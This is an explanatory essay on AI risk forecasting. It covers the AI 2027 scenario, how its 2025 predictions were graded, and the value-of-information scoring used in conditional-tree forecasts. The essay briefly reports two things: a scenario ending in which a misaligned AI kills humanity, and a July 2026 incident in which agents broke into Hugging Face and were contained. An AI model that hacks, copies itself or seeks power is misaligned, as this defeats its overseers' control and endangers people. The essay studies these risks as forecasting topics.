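Scenario sets usually describe each future briefly, but *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, describes a single future month by month. Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, had written a similar piece called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says that a reader who missed the date on the 2021 essay might take it for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. That is a good record for one essay, but people noticed it partly because it had turned out well.

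In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, and each model helps to build the next while China tries to catch up. In late 2027, researchers find evidence that the newest model is misaligned, and a committee has to decide whether to continue or slow down. In one ending, the company continues and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can control, but a small group of people gains enormous power. Both endings follow from the same events up to this decision, so the story can't show what would follow from slower progress or an earlier agreement with China.

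Quantitative models supply much of the scenario's timetable. One estimates when companies will have a superhuman coder. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, quotes the definition as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, but faster and more cheaply. Another model estimates how much such systems would accelerate research. If they doubled the speed of research, a year's progress would take six months, and the resulting systems could speed it up again. Supporting forecasts cover computing power, the theft of AI models and the goals that AI systems might acquire. War games and expert comments informed the scenario's political events.

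The models' simulations give a wide range of dates, and the story follows just one path, on which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. One weak estimate can also shift a whole model. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's review of an older, very detailed forecast by Ajeya Cotra. She was close on spending and the price of computing, but most of her forecast's error came from assuming that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%.

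*The AI 2027 Report* (2025), a repost of the opening of *AI 2027*, calls the scenario its writers' "best guess" about what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. A footnote explains that the story was closer to their single most likely timing and that their median dates were somewhat later. The title gives a single year, but by one critic's count, the two main forecasters' later estimates leave more than a century between their 10th and 90th percentile dates for superintelligence.

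*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that the AI 2027 scenario will look too fast in hindsight because something unlikely that it left out will have happened. A scenario that follows the most likely course at every step can still have a timetable that is probably far too short. Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which takes two months but has a 20% chance of being delayed by a year. If every step goes the most likely way, the project finishes in 20 months. But the chance of no delay is only 11%, and the average and median times are both 44 months.

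### Does the detail help?

A common objection to detailed scenarios is that added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a scenario makes 20 claims and each has a 90% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all 20 are right is 12%. People tend to overestimate this kind of probability, and a vivid story with charts and footnotes probably makes the error worse.

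The writers can accept this arithmetic because they don't claim events will follow their story exactly. They argue that working through the whole course of events reveals connections that would be missed in a list of probabilities, much as armies learn from gaming out wars that may never happen, and that concrete claims let others check later who was right. The main conclusion also doesn't depend on every detail. Superhuman AI could arrive soon without any theft by China, for example, so the central claim is more likely than the full story.

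This reply is sound but incomplete. Details that the central claim doesn't need also make it feel more likely, and many readers will remember the story but not the footnote. A second full story with a much later date would have corrected that impression better than a footnote.

Detail does give critics something definite to dispute. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects to the ending in which AI uses biological weapons to kill nearly everyone and drones to hunt down the survivors. He thinks technologies already under development would make such a "clean victory" much less realistic. Cleaner indoor air would slow an epidemic, and passive tests could detect an infection within hours or recognise a virus nobody had seen before. His objection addresses only one route to extinction, and an AI that powerful might find another, but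 developing these defences would help in many futures.

### Grading the predictions

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, compared its predictions for 2025 with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the forecast pace. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as agents that impress people but often bungle tasks, seemed to be on schedule.

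The average combines very different results:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The programming score rose by only about a fifth as much as forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, people in a separate survey were also too optimistic about this test, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the revenue of AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses that survey. Such comparisons matter because a forecaster can be wrong and still be more accurate than others.

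The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. The 65% figure weights categories such as revenue and computing power equally. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the writers preferred not to rely on those figures because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power.

One grade is especially uncertain because the writers published a graph that contained an error. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of programming tasks that AI can complete reliably. Progress on this measure ran at 66% of the pace on the published graph, but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the story, so the grade depends on which of the two is treated as the forecast.

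The estimate of how much AI speeds up research also looks bad because the writers decided that they had overestimated this effect at the start of 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was close to their original estimate for the start. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project says that there was real progress during the year and that the grade is arguably too harsh.

In the story, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, which begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the story's speed, those figures would become about 32 and 51 months, putting the rise between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for this moves the rise to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026 it had raised its estimate of the pace to "more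 like 75%". Without the adjustment for slower growth, that would put the rise between about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

This kind of grading can show whether AI is improving about as fast as forecast. It gives much less information about the later part of the scenario, which depends on AI speeding up its own development. Progress could run at 65% of the forecast pace until 2027 and then either accelerate or meet an unforeseen obstacle. A reader of the LessWrong copy adds that one can grade revenue but not the claim that a model is aligned, at least until something goes badly wrong. Accurate predictions for 2025 therefore shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether AI would kill people in 2030.

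### Asking what would change a forecaster's mind

A conditional forecast estimates the probability of an outcome, assuming that a given event or scenario occurs. The ratings in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* are conditional forecasts because the experts assumed that governments and companies would take no further measures against AI risks. A high probability of harm under that assumption isn't a prediction that harm will happen, since people may take further measures.

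Some projects combine conditional forecasts with a set of scenarios. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wrote four scenarios for 2030 and asked forecasters related questions. *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* warns that only five or six people answered the average question, so new arguments could easily move the results.

Conditional forecasts can also show which early events deserve attention. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a method that the Forecasting Research Institute developed for this purpose. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030,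 and that would raise the estimate a lot. Next, the interviewer asked what could happen by a later date, such as 2050, to raise it further.

Most interviewees described events too vaguely to check later whether they had happened. A team of writers therefore turned the ideas into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters made quick guesses, and the team kept some of the questions for longer study.

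McCaslin and colleagues score a question by how far its answer would be expected to move someone's estimate. Let C be the early event and U the catastrophe. The value of information, or VOI, is:

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)]

D measures the distance between a new probability p and an old one q:

D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If an answer leaves the estimate unchanged, D is zero. The formula multiplies each possible change by its probability, so a shocking event scores badly if it almost certainly won't happen. The highest possible score belongs to a question that reveals for certain whether the catastrophe will occur:

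maximum VOI = −q × ln(q) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − q)

Dividing by this maximum makes scores comparable between people who start with very different estimates.

One superforecaster's answers show how the formula works. The forecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and gave a 0.5% chance to an event in which AI systems deny many people access to things such as money, voting or the internet. If that happened, the forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10%. The risk if it doesn't happen can be calculated from these numbers, because the weighted average of the two conditional risks must be 0.1%.

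| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Risk of extinction afterwards | 10% | 0.05% |
| D | 0.3666 | 0.00015 |
| Probability × D | 0.00183 | 0.00015 |

The question scores 25% because its VOI is 0.00198 out of a maximum of 0.00791. In this person's view, half the risk of extinction lies in the 0.5% of futures where the event happens. A question with a 50% chance of a "yes" would score about 0.25% if its answer would move the risk only to 0.12% or 0.08%.

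### Which questions scored well

The average scores below are percentages of the maximum. Eleven experts, most of them worried about AI, each answered a few of the questions.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million unintended deaths and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems deny many people money, votes, movement or internet access | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
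| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Heavy AI investment continues despite poor safety | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| Nobody has built an aligned artificial general intelligence | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

McCaslin and colleagues compared their new questions with ten popular ones from forecasting sites. The best popular question, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Nine of the thirteen new questions in the main comparison scored higher. Among questions that close by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. This is reasonable evidence that interviewing experts produces more useful questions than selecting popular ones, though the superforecasters also helped choose most of the new questions.

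The ranking of the individual questions is much less certain. The second question's average of 3.6% would fall to about 0.5% without the answer from the person in the worked example. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, and one question that the team had picked at random from its low-ranked group came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

The two groups would also disagree more about the probability of extinction if nobody had built an aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070. The experts would raise their estimate by half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, probably because they would suspect that nobody had built any artificial general intelligence.

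The answer to a question can therefore inform both sides without settling their dispute. McCaslin and colleagues use a separate measure, the value of discrimination, for how much two people expect a question to reduce their disagreement. The institute's related study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together one group that put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and another that put it at 0.12%. The two groups searched for questions closing by 2030 whose answers would change their minds most.

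The experts expected to learn much less by 2030 than later. The average score was 0.6% for questions closing by 2030 and 5.9% for those closing between 2040 and 2070. This is discouraging for a government that wants early warning, especially if it shares the experts' fear that catastrophe could come before the more informative dates. A high-scoring question can also resolve too late to be useful. For example, a million deaths would be very informative, but a government would want to act before then.

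The score also measures what would change a forecaster's opinion, whether or not the change would make it more accurate, so a forecaster with a poor understanding of AI may give a high score to an irrelevant event. Asking about combinations of events is a further way to check forecasters' reasoning. In a later survey, seven superforecasters considered every combination of four of the events and gave an average extinction risk of 0.94%. They would multiply this by almost 11 if all four events happened and by 0.3 if none did.

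### Have any of the events happened?

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast the extinction question, four of the early events, and the risk of extinction with and without each event. By October 2026, none of the events in the table above had reached its closing date. One way for the question about access to resolve "yes" is for AI systems to bar 5% of a country's adults from voting, and no reported event comes close to that. Revenue from AI has grown far faster than the required rate, but that growth must continue until 2030 for the revenue question to resolve "yes".

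The question about shutting down a power-seeking AI is the closest to resolving "yes". To count, a system that cost more than $5 million must show behaviour such as hacking, spreading copies of itself or entering important computer systems, and developers must then try to disable or destroy it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might qualify, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents responsible. A strict judge could object that OpenAI stopped the agents without trying to disable the underlying model, and that hacking during a test isn't power-seeking.

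If the incident does count, the groups' own answers imply that the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.25% to about 0.6%, and the experts' from 17% to about 24%. Perhaps the changes should be larger, because the forecasters were imagining an event at any time before 2050, and this one came about three years after they answered. McCaslin and colleagues want to return to their forecasters in 2030 to see whether they change their minds as they said they would. Asking them about the July incident now would be an easy first test.
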